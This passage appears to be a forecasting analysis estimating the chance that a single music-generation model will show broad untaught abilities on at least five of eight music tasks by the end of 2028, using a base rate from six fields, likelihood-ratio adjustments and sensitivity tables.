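Will anyone publish test scores by 31 December 2028 showing that a single model for generating recorded music can do at least five of the following eight tasks from a prompt, without any change to its weights?

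- Separate a singer from the band
- Add a bass part to a song
- Write out the notes of a recording
- Arrange a piano piece for strings
- Move a song to another key without changing its speed
- Name the chords
- Remove noise from an old recording
- Mark where the key changes

The test must use at least 100 pieces per task and count only the first attempt at each. On tasks with a right answer, the model must score at least halfway between a trivial method and the best specialised program. If guessing scores 20% and the best program scores 80%, the model needs 50%. On other tasks, listeners must accept more than half of the results. A task doesn't count if the developer's published account lists it as part of the training. Outsiders must be able to repeat the test. General-purpose models qualify if they generate the music themselves. If nobody runs such a test, the answer is no.

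The base rate can come from the six fields covered earlier: images, video, speech, music, robots, and proteins with genomes. Two of them, video and images, have had roughly comparable results, with one model scored on at least five tasks that its developer was not known to have taught, in tests that outsiders could repeat. Speech falls short because Xiaomi published scores for only two of its five tasks, and robots because nobody outside Generalist seems to have measured GEN-1.5. From GPT-3's release until each field's first such result, or until October 2026 if there was none, the six fields waited about 36 years in total. Two results in 36 years is a rate of about 5.5% a year. Over the 2.25 years left until the deadline, this gives

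chance = 1 − e^(−0.055 × 2.25) = 12%

Counting only the famous jumps would inflate this number. Somebody has claimed a GPT-3 moment in language, video, speech and robots, so a forecaster who used only those four fields would conclude that every field has one. The count includes music and proteins because nothing comparable has happened there, and excludes GPT-3 itself because it prompted the question. Even these six fields are a biased sample, since people had claimed or looked for a jump in all of them.

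The next step is to adjust for the four signs and recent events. This is easiest with odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no. A 12% chance is odds of 0.136, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Guessed ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak untaught abilities | 0.7 | Few people have looked, and a small piano model learned almost nothing from its examples |
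| Cost of adaptation | 1 | Nobody has published a trend |
| Varied data | 0.7 | Open music models have far less data than MiMo-Audio had |
| Prompt format | 0.8 | Most services accept only lyrics and a style, but some open models accept sound |
| Recent pace | 2 | Both results and both near misses came in 2025 and 2026, and general-purpose models are improving |

Multiplied together, these ratios come to 0.78. The odds fall to 0.107, which is a chance of about 10%.

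Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Change | Base rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Count speech and robots as successes | 23% | 19% |
| Count all four successes, but only from January 2025, and drop the adjustment for recent pace | 67% | 44% |
| Add ten quiet fields with no such result | 4% | 3% |
| Also require a search of the training data for every task | 3% | 2% |
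| Treat the three unfavourable signs as one, with a ratio of 0.7 | 12% | 16% |

No field has had a success in the row that requires a search, so the calculation uses half a success instead of zero, a common rough correction. Music models may have few untaught abilities because varied data is scarce. If so, the main forecast counts the same problem twice, and the last row allows for that overlap.

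Changing which fields and years are counted moves the forecast between 3% and 44%, far more than the signs do. The 44% is the least trustworthy figure because its count starts in January 2025, just before a cluster of successes that the forecaster already knows about. But if something has really changed since then, such as much larger budgets, the long-run rate is too low. Two years of results are too few to tell whether it has.

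The forecast would change with new evidence and with time. Suppose that at the end of 2027 a music model does two of the eight tasks, though not well. The ratio for weak untaught abilities might then rise from 0.7 to 3. But with only a year left, the base rate would have fallen to about 5%, so the forecast would rise only to about 15%.
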